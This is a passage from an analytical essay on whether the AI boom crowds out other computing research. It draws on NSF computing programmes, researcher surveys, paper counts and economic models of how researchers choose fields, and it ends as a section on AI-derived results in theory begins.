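Scientists once influenced chip design by buying the first and largest machines. Now AI companies outspend them, and some design chips that nobody else can buy. Jack Dongarra, who won the Turing Award for numerical software that scientists everywhere use, wrote *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* with Reed and Gannon (2026). The paper calls scientific computing "increasingly a specialized, policy-driven niche" on hardware built for larger markets.

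Dongarra and colleagues nevertheless tell scientists to adapt, as earlier generations did when vector supercomputers gave way to clusters. One of the methods they recommend, iterative refinement, solves a system of equations *Ax* = *b* in three steps:

1. Find a rough solution *x* in low precision.
2. Calculate the remaining error, *r* = *b* − *Ax*, in double precision.
3. Solve *Ad* = *r* in low precision, add *d* to *x*, and repeat from step 2 until the error is small enough.

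Most of the arithmetic happens in low precision, but the answer can still reach double-precision accuracy. It may never reach that accuracy if the equations are so sensitive that the rough solutions are useless.

They also think AI can complement simulation. An AI model trained on past weather can produce a ten-day forecast in seconds instead of hours, but it can't predict rare events such as tornadoes, which detailed simulations can. They also want the government to fund large prototypes costing tens of millions of dollars each, and a national project to cut the energy needed for a trusted scientific result about a hundredfold. Many scientific teams have short grants and lack the resources to rewrite a program for a chip feature that may disappear two years later, as the B300 shows.

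### Access to shared computers

University AI researchers are short of hardware too. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt AI data centre has 40,000 GPUs. The survey covered only AI researchers, so it doesn't establish whether researchers in graphics or scientific computing have more GPUs or fewer.

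American researchers without enough computing of their own can apply to ACCESS, an NSF-funded system that allocates time on shared machines around the country. It offers small allocations quickly and larger ones after a competitive review, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. ACCESS is open to researchers in any discipline, whatever the size of their institution or project, but those at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Most of that period came before the rush for AI hardware, so AI is unlikely to have caused the imbalance.

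The NSF award behind ACCESS ends in 2027. *NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem*, the call for proposals that set the system up, now has the status "Archived". Separate awards pay for the computers themselves, and in August 2026 NSF listed that programme as "Waiting for new publication". A research group planning a four-year project can't be sure how it will get computing time in the later years, although neither label means that NSF has decided to stop. The 2026 budget request also proposed an 83% cut to NSF's supercomputing money, which Congress did not adopt.

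NSF has meanwhile moved towards a permanent system for AI. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. By spring 2026 it had reached 6,000 students, according to NSF. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas centre. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on around ten state and regional hubs for AI infrastructure, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*.

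Some of this money helps people outside AI, because ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot share machines. Both use Bridges-2, a computer at PSC, a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh. Johnson's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes NSF upgrades to several ACCESS computers, with some of the new capacity available through NAIRR. A chemist can use a GPU that NSF bought with AI in mind if the rules allow it and AI users haven't filled the queue.

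Allen and Taufer ask whether the new national resources will serve computing research beyond AI. If NSF replaces ACCESS with an equally open program, researchers outside AI may lose little. But if NAIRR becomes the main way to get computing time, a researcher in fluid dynamics may have to add AI to a project to qualify, as some already do to win grants.

The choice of chips matters as much as the rules. Suppose a university centre replaces 100 H100s with 100 B300s. Its peak FP8 speed more than doubles, but its double-precision speed on general units falls by 96%, from 3,400 trillion to 125 trillion operations a second. The centre could report a large increase in computing power while its simulation users had far less than before. Systems researchers, by contrast, may need to replace a machine's operating system or rewire its network, which operators of shared supercomputers rarely allow.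 More GPUs would not help them unless NSF also paid for machines they could modify.

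## Surveys and statements by researchers

Hiring records and paper counts show where researchers end up, but not why. A database researcher who starts publishing on machine learning may find the subject more interesting, or may see no other way to pay students. Surveys and essays can reveal such motives, and researchers may also admit in them to relabelling their work. They are poor evidence of how common these motives and relabelling are, because people with a complaint have more reason to answer a survey or write an essay.

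### Software engineering researchers

Before ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference, 280 researchers completed a survey about their community. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) analysed the answers that 244 of them gave to three open questions. (LLMs are large language models.) None of the questions mentioned AI, so respondents who wrote about it did so unprompted.

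| Question | Answers | Raised AI | Expressed concern about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does not work in the community? | 233 | 20% | 14% |
| What do you fear for the next generation? | 208 | 31% | 21% |
| What one change would you make? | 215 | 7% | 2% |

Across the three questions, 28% of respondents expressed a concern about AI at least once, but these concerns covered much more than the crowding out of other research. Some respondents expected fake papers and fake reviews, and others worried about energy use or about students who never learn the underlying methods. One wrote that "AI-slop" was "crowding out more meaningful research", and another thought that good work in other areas was getting lost. Saghi and colleagues do not say how many respondents complained about crowding out. When respondents described what was already going wrong, they complained most often about peer review,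 and only 6% made AI their main theme.

*How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026) reports that the respondents were mainly tenured faculty from Europe, most with over 11 years' experience. The fears for the next generation therefore come largely from its supervisors, whose tenure lets them ignore funding fashions more easily than their junior colleagues can. Only a quarter of respondents were in North America, according to *From Papers to Progress* (2026), so most work outside the American funding system. Saghi and colleagues relied on a single AI model to sort the answers. When the model sorted them again, it assigned the same main theme to 147 of 150, but this consistency does not show that the themes were right.

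The three questions did not ask whether people had changed their topic or wording to win grants, but some respondents described a related pressure. According to *The Competence Crisis* (2026), another analysis of the survey, researchers said they shape their work to get papers accepted rather than to be useful to industry. That pressure would exist without AI, but it could draw more researchers to AI if reviewers favour AI papers.

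Mathematicians have made more effort to hear from junior researchers. Fields medallists had already criticised AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions because they thought this group had the most at stake. A similar survey in computing, with a question about grants, would be more informative than another survey of tenured professors.

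### Checking the complaint against published papers

Saghi and colleagues also classified 4,790 research papers from software engineering's three main conferences, so readers can compare the complaint about crowding out with what the conferences published. AI's share of the papers rose from 13% in 2018 to 55% in 2025, while the number of other papers barely changed, from 332 to 348. The table compares the average number of papers a year in 2018–2022 and 2023–2025.

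| Conference | Change in AI papers a year | Change in other papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | +107.5 | +35.3 |
| ICSE | +68.5 | +17.7 |
| FSE | +31.2 | −37.6 |
| All three | +207.1 | +15.4 |

FSE is the only one of the three where AI could have displaced other papers outright. Even if every additional AI paper there replaced another paper, that would leave about six of the 38 lost papers a year unexplained. Saghi and colleagues point out that they can't show AI caused the fall because they have no data on rejected papers.

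Trends also differ widely between topics, which the totals don't show. Papers without AI became less common in 12 of the 21 areas of software engineering that Saghi and colleagues distinguish. Software design had the largest decline, losing 5.8 non-AI papers a year while gaining only 1.5 AI papers. Research on generating software tests gained 14.1 non-AI papers and 22.7 AI papers a year. A specialist in design and a specialist in testing could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of their own areas over the same decade.

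Of the 1,318 AI papers published since 2023, 93% address a problem that the field was already studying between 2018 and 2022, such as repairing faulty programs. Researchers who work on program repair may feel that they are still studying the same problem and have only adopted a better tool. Saghi and colleagues counted a paper as AI only if AI was a central method or subject, so the change is more than relabelling. The 93% figure is less certain than the paper counts because an AI model judged from the title and abstract whether each problem was new, and no human coders independently checked those judgements.

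### AI researchers on their own field

AI researchers also think that parts of their field are neglected. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Nearly all worked on AI, so the survey can't show how researchers in databases or networking see the boom.

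Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 260 chose reasoning. The panel describes formal reasoning, which guarantees that a conclusion follows from the given facts, as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. Only 37% of those who answered thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. But 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person would have to be symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules. Many AI researchers evidently thought in early 2025 that their field needed more of the symbolic methods it had stopped favouring. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and the same people might give a lower estimate today.

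Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 58% named a lack of research resources as a concern. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because two thirds of them considered the topic relevant to their own research, and specialists in most subjects would probably say that theirs needs more money.

In the introduction to its report, the panel also notes that the move of AI researchers to companies calls into question the role of academic AI research and universities' ability to keep students and recruit faculty. In the chapter on ethics and safety, it asks whether academics need much larger computing budgets and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest. Professors in AI can thus feel short of resources compared with companies, even while colleagues in other areas envy their grants.

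### Following the money

In an article for the Computing Community Consortium, a CRA body that helps researchers plan future directions, Allen and Taufer describe how national priorities could narrow computing research. They write that large public investments in AI and quantum computing may lead researchers and universities to conclude that they need to fit such priorities to win grants. Universities may then concentrate their hiring, equipment, graduate courses and internal funds in areas where outside money appears to be available. Professors may also move toward these areas because departments give weight to grants in promotion decisions.

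On this account, beliefs about funding matter as well as the funding itself. Suppose a department wrongly decides NSF has lost interest in compilers. It hires no compiler researchers, and its existing staff submit fewer compiler proposals. NSF then makes fewer compiler awards because it receives fewer good proposals, and the department's belief seems correct. An area could decline this way even if no official decided to cut it.

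The time it takes to apply could add to the pressure. Allen and Taufer point out that universities recover some of the cost of administering grants, but not the time professors spend on unsuccessful proposals. A professor with a heavy teaching load can write only a few proposals a year and has good reason to avoid topics that seem unlikely to win funding. NSF's CISE Research Initiation Initiative has offered an alternative for early-career faculty outside the traditional research universities, but its latest call is now archived and inactive, which makes this option less certain.

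Allen and Taufer say this concern still needs evidence, and they propose surveys, interviews and workshops to test it. Harvard's AI-themed searches are one example of the behavior they describe, though mostly in sciences other than computing.

### How computer science and law is adapting

Researchers in computer science and law study questions that need both subjects, such as whether a method of releasing statistics meets Europe's legal standard for anonymous data. They have had their own symposium since 2019. In *SoK*, a paper on the symposium's scope and mission, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) write that the community can no longer count on winning US federal grants "with a reasonable amount of time and effort", as it could in 2019.

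Feigenbaum and Weitzner see generative AI as a possible way to attract research funding. Many people, including some in the US administration, believe that generative AI changes everything or that the country must compete with China over it. Feigenbaum and Weitzner argue that these people have good reason to fund legal research on the technology, since even opponents of AI regulation want laws that help their companies. They advise the community to make this case at every opportunity. They also suggest that the AI industry could become a crucial source of money, though few of the symposium's past authors have had industry funding.

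The shortage they describe comes from a general retreat in federal support for science, not from competition with AI. AI may even leave this field with more money than it would otherwise have had, though the field may have to change what it studies to get it. Generative AI raises hard legal questions, such as how small companies should pay the owners of works they use for training, so a researcher who takes up the subject isn't necessarily just relabelling their work. Someone who studies encryption law would find it harder to connect their work to AI.

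Feigenbaum and Weitzner describe ten papers as models for the field, six of which are not about AI or machine learning. These six cover subjects such as age checks on websites, contact-tracing apps and whether a court can force a defendant to decrypt a device. If papers like these became rare at the symposium over the next few years, that would suggest researchers had moved to better-funded topics, though the growing legal importance of AI could have the same effect. The paper is evidence that two senior researchers recommend this move, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed topic.

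### Telling a new topic from a new label

Grant proposals could show how often researchers change direction, which testimony can't. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far proposals to NSF and the National Institutes of Health from 2023 to 2025 departed from the same researcher's proposals in the previous two years. The measure is the cosine distance between two texts:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

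Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that represent the content of each text, and a distance of 0 means the mix of content is the same. In a much simplified, invented example, each proposal has one number for databases and one for machine learning. If a researcher's old proposal is (9, 1) and the new one is (8, 3), the researcher has added a little machine learning to a database project, and the distance is only 0.03. If the new proposal is instead (2, 9), the researcher has largely changed subject, and the distance is 0.68.

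The study used this measure to test whether people who write proposals with language models move further from their earlier work, and found no detectable link. That result concerns AI as a writing tool, but researchers could apply the same measure to proposals about AI to see how many were close to what the applicant had proposed before. Relabelling a proposal would change its wording and so increase the measured distance, even if the research stayed the same. Comparing the papers that came out of each grant would help to correct for that.

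### Whether AI deserves its growth

In *More collegiate FOMO* (2024), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticises universities' rush to announce AI initiatives and argues that computer science, and machine learning in particular, has been "over-funded for decades". Bender argues that channelling money for all kinds of inquiry through one discipline makes it too powerful and leaves the others short of funds. Bender wants universities to fund basic research across disciplines instead, especially the humanities and social sciences. This would not necessarily help databases or networking, since Bender considers computer science as a whole over-funded. Bender also finds it hard to fault colleagues who describe their interests to fit the available money, which suggests that relabelling is familiar in universities.

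Bender gives no figures, and "for decades" is hard to reconcile with the AI winters or the years when neural network research had modest budgets. Other critics object more narrowly to the dominance of one method. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites warnings from 2018 and 2021 about deep learning and corporate influence. A researcher interviewed in *Communications of the ACM* argued that the focus on deep learning hides problems the method handles badly, such as planning, and that public agencies should support work companies don't want to fund. Language models have since become much better at planning, but the argument for public funding still applies to any research that companies have no reason to pay for.

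AAAI (2025), by contrast, told the US government that federal funding for AI had paid off and should continue. Its examples include NSF's decades of support for neural networks and military funding for research that led to a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award. AAAI represents many of the people who would receive the money, and it lists successes but not the grants that failed. The successes are still very large, and they are strong evidence against any claim that the money was wasted. Bender and AAAI disagree mainly about what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and neither offers evidence on that.

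The AI boom has put some AI researchers at a disadvantage. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) advise academics who can no longer compete with companies. They recall that ten years earlier, a decent desktop computer was enough for leading research. By 2023, a single experiment, in which a program learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft, used 720 GPUs for nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They compare an academic whose topic attracts a big AI company to the owner of a small shop when Walmart opens next door. But they accept that larger models trained on more data work better, so they aren't complaining that the money went to a bad idea.

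More money would not entirely solve the problem Togelius and Yannakakis describe, because a large AI project needs many people to work together for months or years, while doctoral students need first-author papers of their own. They suggest studying models that companies have released, building small ones, or choosing problems that few people care about yet. They compare changing one's research because of competition from companies to adjusting it to suit a funder such as NSF, and remark that the latter might at least bring in some money. They add that funded projects helped them secure their own posts, though they don't say that they changed topic to win the funding.

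Both had succeeded in a niche, helping to build a research community around programs that generate content for video games. The subject was obscure at the time but later proved useful for training AI systems to cope with unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that such work is harder to publish at the most influential AI conferences. They also had tenure when they wrote, whereas a doctoral student who follows their advice has to find a department willing to hire in a subject that few people care about.

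## Economic theory and natural experiments

Nobody can observe how much money and talent database research would have had without the AI boom, so economists try to estimate effects of this kind. They model how researchers choose between fields, and they look for natural experiments, which are events outside researchers' control that affected some people or fields and not others. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, defence and patents, and some of it applies to computing better than the rest.

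### Where 500 new researchers come from

Suppose AI receives an extra $100 million a year, enough to pay for 500 researchers at $200,000 each. If the total number of researchers is fixed, all 500 come from other fields. If half of them are newly trained, other fields lose 250.

The second figure is right only if none of the new recruits would have joined another research field. A graduate who would otherwise have gone into banking adds to the total number of researchers, but if the alternative was a thesis on compilers, compiler research has one fewer person, even though no compiler researcher has left. Recruits from abroad don't reduce the number of people working on databases and networking in the United States, but they may leave a gap in another country.

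The calculation also assumes that pay stays the same, but Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that pay rises with funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay increases the number of scientists only slightly, so much of any funding increase goes to higher wages. Goolsbee concluded from US wage data that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, funding expected to cover the work of 500 researchers would cover the work of about 330 to 385.

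Higher pay also affects employers who received none of the money. Imagine a country with 10,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, 2,000 of them in AI. AI's budget rises from $400 million to $500 million, while the budget for all other fields stays at $1.6 billion. All employers must pay the same wage, and they spend their entire budgets on wages.

| How the number of researchers responds to pay | New wage | AI gains | Other fields lose |
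|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $210,000 | 381 | 381 |
| Grows 1% for each 1% rise in pay | about $205,000 | 440 | 193 |
| Grows as needed at the old wage | $200,000 | 500 | 0 |

In the top row, $20 million of the new money pays for raises for existing AI staff, so AI gains 381 people instead of 500. Other fields lose those 381 people even though nobody has cut their budgets, so a table of government spending would not show the loss.

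A single wage for everyone is unrealistic. Goolsbee found the largest raises in specialities close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not share in them. If AI works the same way, it should raise pay much more for systems researchers who can speed up the training of large models than for specialists in programming language theory. Universities would then find it harder to keep the systems researchers. The wide pay gap between AI researchers and other scientists also suggests that people can't move freely between fields, because an influx from lower-paid fields would have narrowed it.

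Goolsbee studied government spending, whereas companies have driven most of the rise in AI pay. The mechanism should be the same whoever pays, but the percentages are nearly thirty years old and come from a different labour market. The supply of AI researchers has grown quickly since then, so computing belongs somewhere below the top row of the table.

### Why researchers crowd into the same field

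Even if researchers choose freely and nobody misjudges AI's value, too many of them may choose to work on AI. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) explain why, using a model in which a fixed number of researchers compete to solve problems and whoever solves a problem first collects its whole value. A newcomer to a crowded problem raises the chance that somebody will solve it, but also lowers the other researchers' chances of solving it first. The newcomer's expected reward is therefore larger than the value they add.

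If *m* researchers work on a problem of value *z*, and *P*(*m*) is the chance that one of them solves it, then

- each researcher expects to earn *z* · *P*(*m*) / *m*
- one more researcher adds *z* · *P*′(*m*), where *P*′ is the rate at which the chance rises with *m*.

Researchers keep moving between fields until the average expected value per researcher is equal across them, but society does best when the expected value added by one more researcher is equal. In an invented example, an AI problem is worth $400 million, a database problem is worth $100 million, and there are 1,300 researchers. The chance that *m* researchers solve a problem is *P*(*m*) = *m* / (100 + *m*), which has the shape that Hopenhayn and Squintani take from standard models of patent races.

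| | AI researchers | Database researchers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose for themselves | 1,100 | 200 | $433 million |
| Best for society | 900 | 400 | $440 million |

When researchers choose their own field, they expect about $333,000 each in either one. Moving 200 of them to databases would lower the chance of solving the AI problem only from 92% to 90%, while raising the chance of solving the database problem from 67% to 80%. But nobody would stay in databases, because the expected reward per researcher would fall to $200,000 there and rise to $400,000 in AI.

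In this example, databases have half the researchers they should, yet society loses less than 2% of the total value. Database researchers could therefore be right that competition has badly thinned their field, even if the loss to everyone else is small. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the loss depends on how unequal the problems are in value. With one common distribution of values, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one.

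They find much larger losses once researchers can move on to other problems, partly because people solve the best problems too soon. In their simplest example, two researchers have two years to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. One person has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a year, and two people working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. In the first year, the expected value to society is 1.5 whether both researchers work on the better problem or they split up. But splitting up more often leaves the better problem for the second year, when both can work on it, so over two years it is worth 2.55, compared with 2.50 if both start on the better problem. Each researcher still prefers the better problem, because someone whose colleague is already working on it expects 1.25 from joining in and 0.90 from working alone on the other.

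The second cause is the cost of moving. When one of a hundred researchers solves a problem, the other ninety-nine have to learn a new one. The winner has no reason to consider that cost, which grows with the number of researchers working on the problem. Using estimates of patent values and a cost of $1 million per move, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that competition delivers only 28% of the value of the best allocation. As the cost of moving approaches zero, the figure falls to 17%, because cheaper moves draw even more researchers to the same problems.

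These last two percentages depend too much on the model's assumptions to apply to AI. In this version of the model, society solves the same problems at the same rate under either allocation, so the entire loss comes from retraining. The model also assumes that new problems arrive regardless of which ones researchers solve. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that the distortion would be smaller if solving good problems produced more good problems, as it often has in AI since 2012. And if moving required no retraining and extra researchers never got in each other's way, sending everyone to the best problem would be efficient and the loss would be zero, yet the model puts the loss at 83% when moving requires almost no retraining. The model therefore indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

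"Hot" in this model means a high expected return for each researcher, which can come from easy problems as well as important ones. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. The many papers that test a new language model on a familiar task could be an academic example, since a doctoral student can finish one in months and risks losing credit by waiting. Bryan and Lemus add that a policy to fix these inefficiencies has to take account of inventions that people could have made but didn't, which is difficult with patents and prizes because they reward only actual inventions.

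Grants could do better, because a funder can pay for work in a less popular field before it produces results. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest such support for lower-return research, and they also regard tenure as a subsidy. But they think academic careers may make crowding worse by drawing researchers to a few high-profile breakthroughs. A public funder that favors popular fields would add to the crowding.

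### Too few alternatives

Markets may also neglect a technology that will matter later. In his 2011 paper *Diversity and Technological Progress*, the economist Daron Acemoglu considers a firm that could improve either today's dominant technology or an alternative that nobody needs yet. By the time people want the alternative, someone else will probably have improved on the firm's version and taken the profits. If the chance of someone improving on an invention is 20% a year, a firm that invents something ten years before people want it has only an 11% chance of still owning the best version by then. Society would still benefit from the firm's work, because later versions build on it. The firm therefore invests less in the alternative than would be best for society.

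Acemoglu's partial remedy is a mixture of researchers, some of whom work on unprofitable ideas because they find them interesting or are good at them. The small group that stayed with neural networks through the early 2000s fits this description. Computing has many possible successors to today's methods, and a few people persisting with each could benefit society a good deal even if employing them were never profitable. However, the argument doesn't provide a way to identify which alternatives deserve support, and most unfashionable ideas never have a breakthrough like the one neural networks had in 2012.

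Acemoglu's later lecture, *Distorted Innovation*, extends the argument to differences in companies' profit margins and in the side effects of their technologies. It combines estimates from several studies with rough figures for these differences, and finds suggestive evidence that research goes in the wrong direction. This can happen even if a company isn't mistaken about AI, as long as it earns a larger share of the benefits from AI than from, say, a better method for checking other people's software.

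### When concentration is right

The same models can justify the shift to AI if AI is productive enough, so a field's past share of researchers is not in itself a reason to preserve that share. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's one-year example, putting both researchers on the better problem is best whenever that problem is worth more than three times as much as the other. If it is worth ten times as much, putting both on it yields 5, compared with about 4.1 for assigning one to each problem.

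Benefits to other fields strengthen this case. In the example with 1,300 researchers, researchers collected the full value of what they solved. Suppose instead that the AI result is worth $1.6 billion to society, because researchers in many other fields can use it, while the AI researchers still collect $400 million. The split of 1,100 researchers in AI and 200 in databases is then exactly right. If the AI result is worth more than $1.6 billion, AI has too few researchers.

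Supporters and critics of the shift therefore disagree about how large AI's value to society is relative to its reward to researchers. In this example, that ratio would have to be at least four to justify the shift, while the ratio for databases is one. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that society's return on research is about twice the private return on average, so a fourfold difference between two fields would be large. But AI is an unusual field, and database research also benefits others, which would raise the ratio AI needs. Estimates from average companies in earlier decades can't settle the disagreement.

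Concentration is also easier to defend where researchers add to one another's work than where they duplicate it. One large system may need all of the thousand people building it, but if a thousand people in separate groups are trying to publish the same small improvement, most of them aren't necessary. AI research includes both cases, and counts of papers or posts do not distinguish between them.

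### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

The number of researchers who leave other fields for AI depends on how easily they can switch. The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites proposals on a specific topic instead of letting scientists choose. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how closely the topic of each call matched scientists' earlier research, then estimates how much that match and the money on offer each affected their chance of applying.

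Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but the effect was small compared with that of similarity to the call. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. At that price, the $100 million from the start of this section would shift the research of 100 scientists slightly. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the costs of switching as large.

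The $1 million price is probably too high for computing. Biomedical scientists may be harder to move than computer scientists because they have animals, samples and equipment suited to particular questions, whereas a database researcher can try a machine-learning method with free software. The AI boom has also lasted much longer than any single funding call, and has brought jobs and students as well as grants. But similarity between topics should still matter in computing, which helps explain why so many researchers have brought AI into their old topics. A proposal on databases for AI is much closer to a database researcher's existing work than a proposal on training language models.

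Myers also found that targeted grants may attract scientists who are more productive, by enough to more than offset the grants' extra cost. The fields those scientists come from may therefore lose more than a head count implies.

Researchers who do move far from their earlier work tend to produce less influential work afterwards. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents. They used cosine similarity to compare the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in recent work. Papers closest to the author's earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% for those furthest away.

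People whose research is going badly may be more likely to change topic, which would produce the same pattern even if changing did no harm. To test for this, Hill and colleagues looked at outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly pulled scientists from many fields towards one subject. They found the penalty there too. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of changing topic enough. The reviewer also suggested the timing of rewards and journals' changing preferences as other possible explanations.

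Using journals to identify changes of field can mislead in computing, because a database researcher can start citing machine-learning venues while working on the same problem. When a researcher does move to AI, though, the penalty means that the old field loses an expert and AI gains a beginner. Society could lose from that move even if AI is the more valuable field.

Doctoral students face none of these costs because they have no earlier specialism to give up. If switching fields is costly for established researchers but not for students, AI should draw talent from other fields mainly by attracting people who would otherwise have entered them, as the counts of topic migration also suggested. Crowding out would then be slow to appear in counts of professors and slow to reverse, since a field that misses five years of students can't recover them later.

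### When AI professors leave

Companies' recruitment of AI professors is a natural experiment of a sort, because it hit some universities much harder than others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin traced AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and looked at the start-ups that students from those universities founded. Students at the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning.

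Gofman and Jin think the departure of a university's best AI professors mattered because students then learned less about AI. They tested for local shocks that could be the cause instead, such as the university declining for other reasons or its city becoming a worse place to start a company, and considered them an unlikely explanation.

This is evidence that the AI boom damaged academic AI, and it applies to the rest of computing only by analogy. If losing a deep-learning professor leaves students with less knowledge, then leaving an operating systems post empty after a retirement should leave students knowing less about operating systems. But few students start companies based on what they learned in an operating systems course, so start-ups would be a poor measure of that loss. The study also did not track posts in other areas, so it cannot show what happened when a department used its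 next vacancy to replace the AI professor.

### The doubling of the health research budget

Biomedical research, like AI more recently, received a great deal of money in a short time. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after general inflation. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined the episode as a warning for other sciences that hoped for a similar increase.

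Freeman and Van Reenen report that the share of American papers in biology and medicine did not grow between 1995 and 2005, even though these fields had received a larger share of the country's basic research budget. If the boom had drawn many scientists out of physics or chemistry, biology and medicine should have produced a growing share of papers. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of crowding out in the episode, and it gives little evidence that crowding out occurred.

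The result also has less reassuring explanations. Some of the money may have gone into higher pay, as Goolsbee's argument predicts, and papers can appear years after the grant. Freeman and Van Reenen also warn that nobody knows how many papers biomedical researchers would have published without the increase. Other sciences might have lost good students without publishing fewer papers.

The number of postdocs grew quickly during the doubling. Foreign-born scientists made up much of the increase, and about half of them had doctorates from outside the United States. In terms of the earlier table, the supply of researchers responded, which spared other American fields from losing people. Computing has also relied on foreign students. If visa rules now keep them out, each new AI post is more likely to draw someone from another American field than a biomedical post was in 2000.

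The worst damage was to biomedicine itself after the growth stopped, when people who had trained during the boom were looking for posts and grants that did not exist. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for the NIH's main type of research grant rose by 18% while awards fell by 19%. The success rate fell from 35% to 24% for scientists who had held a grant before, and from 21% to 15% for first-time applicants.

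Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a formula from the economics of investment. If *K* is the number of active researchers, *I* the number who enter each year and *δ* the fraction who leave, then

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. If its funder wants to expand it to 1,500 over five years, adding 100 researchers a year, the field must take in 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches that size, it needs only 75 a year. More than half the entry-level places disappear, although the field is 50% larger and nobody has cut its budget. If the expansion takes twenty years instead, the yearly intake rises gradually from 75 to 99 before dropping back to 75.

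The same could happen to AI if its growth merely slowed. Other fields would not automatically benefit. A department that had hired in machine learning for ten years would have fewer people able to train the next generation in networks or compilers, and AI researchers who moved into those fields would also face the penalty Hill and colleagues describe.

Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren of scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Chance largely decided who won, so comparing the two groups is close to running an experiment. Winning had only a small effect on how much the scientists published, though the effect was larger for younger ones. A field that loses a tenth of its grants may therefore lose much less than a tenth of its papers. But a scientist who narrowly misses one grant can look for another, which is harder when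 every funder is turning away from the same field.

The NIH episode is an imperfect guide to AI in other respects. Its money came from one government agency, and Congress could vote to stop the growth, while companies pay for most of the AI boom. AI also needs people who understand chips, networks and storage more than biomedicine needed chemists and physicists.

### How to test the effect on computing directly

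None of these studies estimates what AI has cost other areas of computing. Topic migration, as Lu and colleagues measured it, is a description of who moved, with no comparison group that the AI boom left alone. Researchers could build such a group from departments. Some universities received a large gift or a state programme for AI, and others of similar size and rank did not. Suppose that the first group went from 30 professors outside AI to 28 on average, and the second from 30 to 29. The estimated effect of the AI money is

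(28 − 30) − (29 − 30) = −1

or one professor per department. The second bracket removes whatever happened to both groups, such as a general hiring freeze.

Donors may choose departments that were already turning towards AI, which would exaggerate the effect. A more serious weakness is that the subtraction also removes any harm that AI did everywhere. If students at every university lost interest in operating systems because of AI, both groups would shrink equally and the estimate would be zero. Comparing fields instead of departments could detect this harm. The fields closest to AI would be the exposed group, much as defence engineers were in Goolsbee's study. But the fields that lose the most people to AI probably also gain the most from AI grants, so the estimate would combine the loss and the gain.

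NSF could support a more precise test with its existing records of which database and networking proposals narrowly won or narrowly missed funding. If the applicants who missed were more likely to publish on AI five years later, the shortage of money in their own fields had led them to move. If both groups moved at the same rate, something other than losing a grant was drawing them to AI.

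## Results AI has returned to theory, software verification and mathematics

The economic case for concentrating on AI is stronger if AI also benefits the fields around it, and in 2026 it began to. Models built by AI companies settled several of the best-known open questions in theoretical computer science, a field whose share of papers had been falling, and proved security properties of widely used software. These fields have quickly gained results and better tools, but there is much less sign that they have gained money or posts.

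### Algorithms and limits

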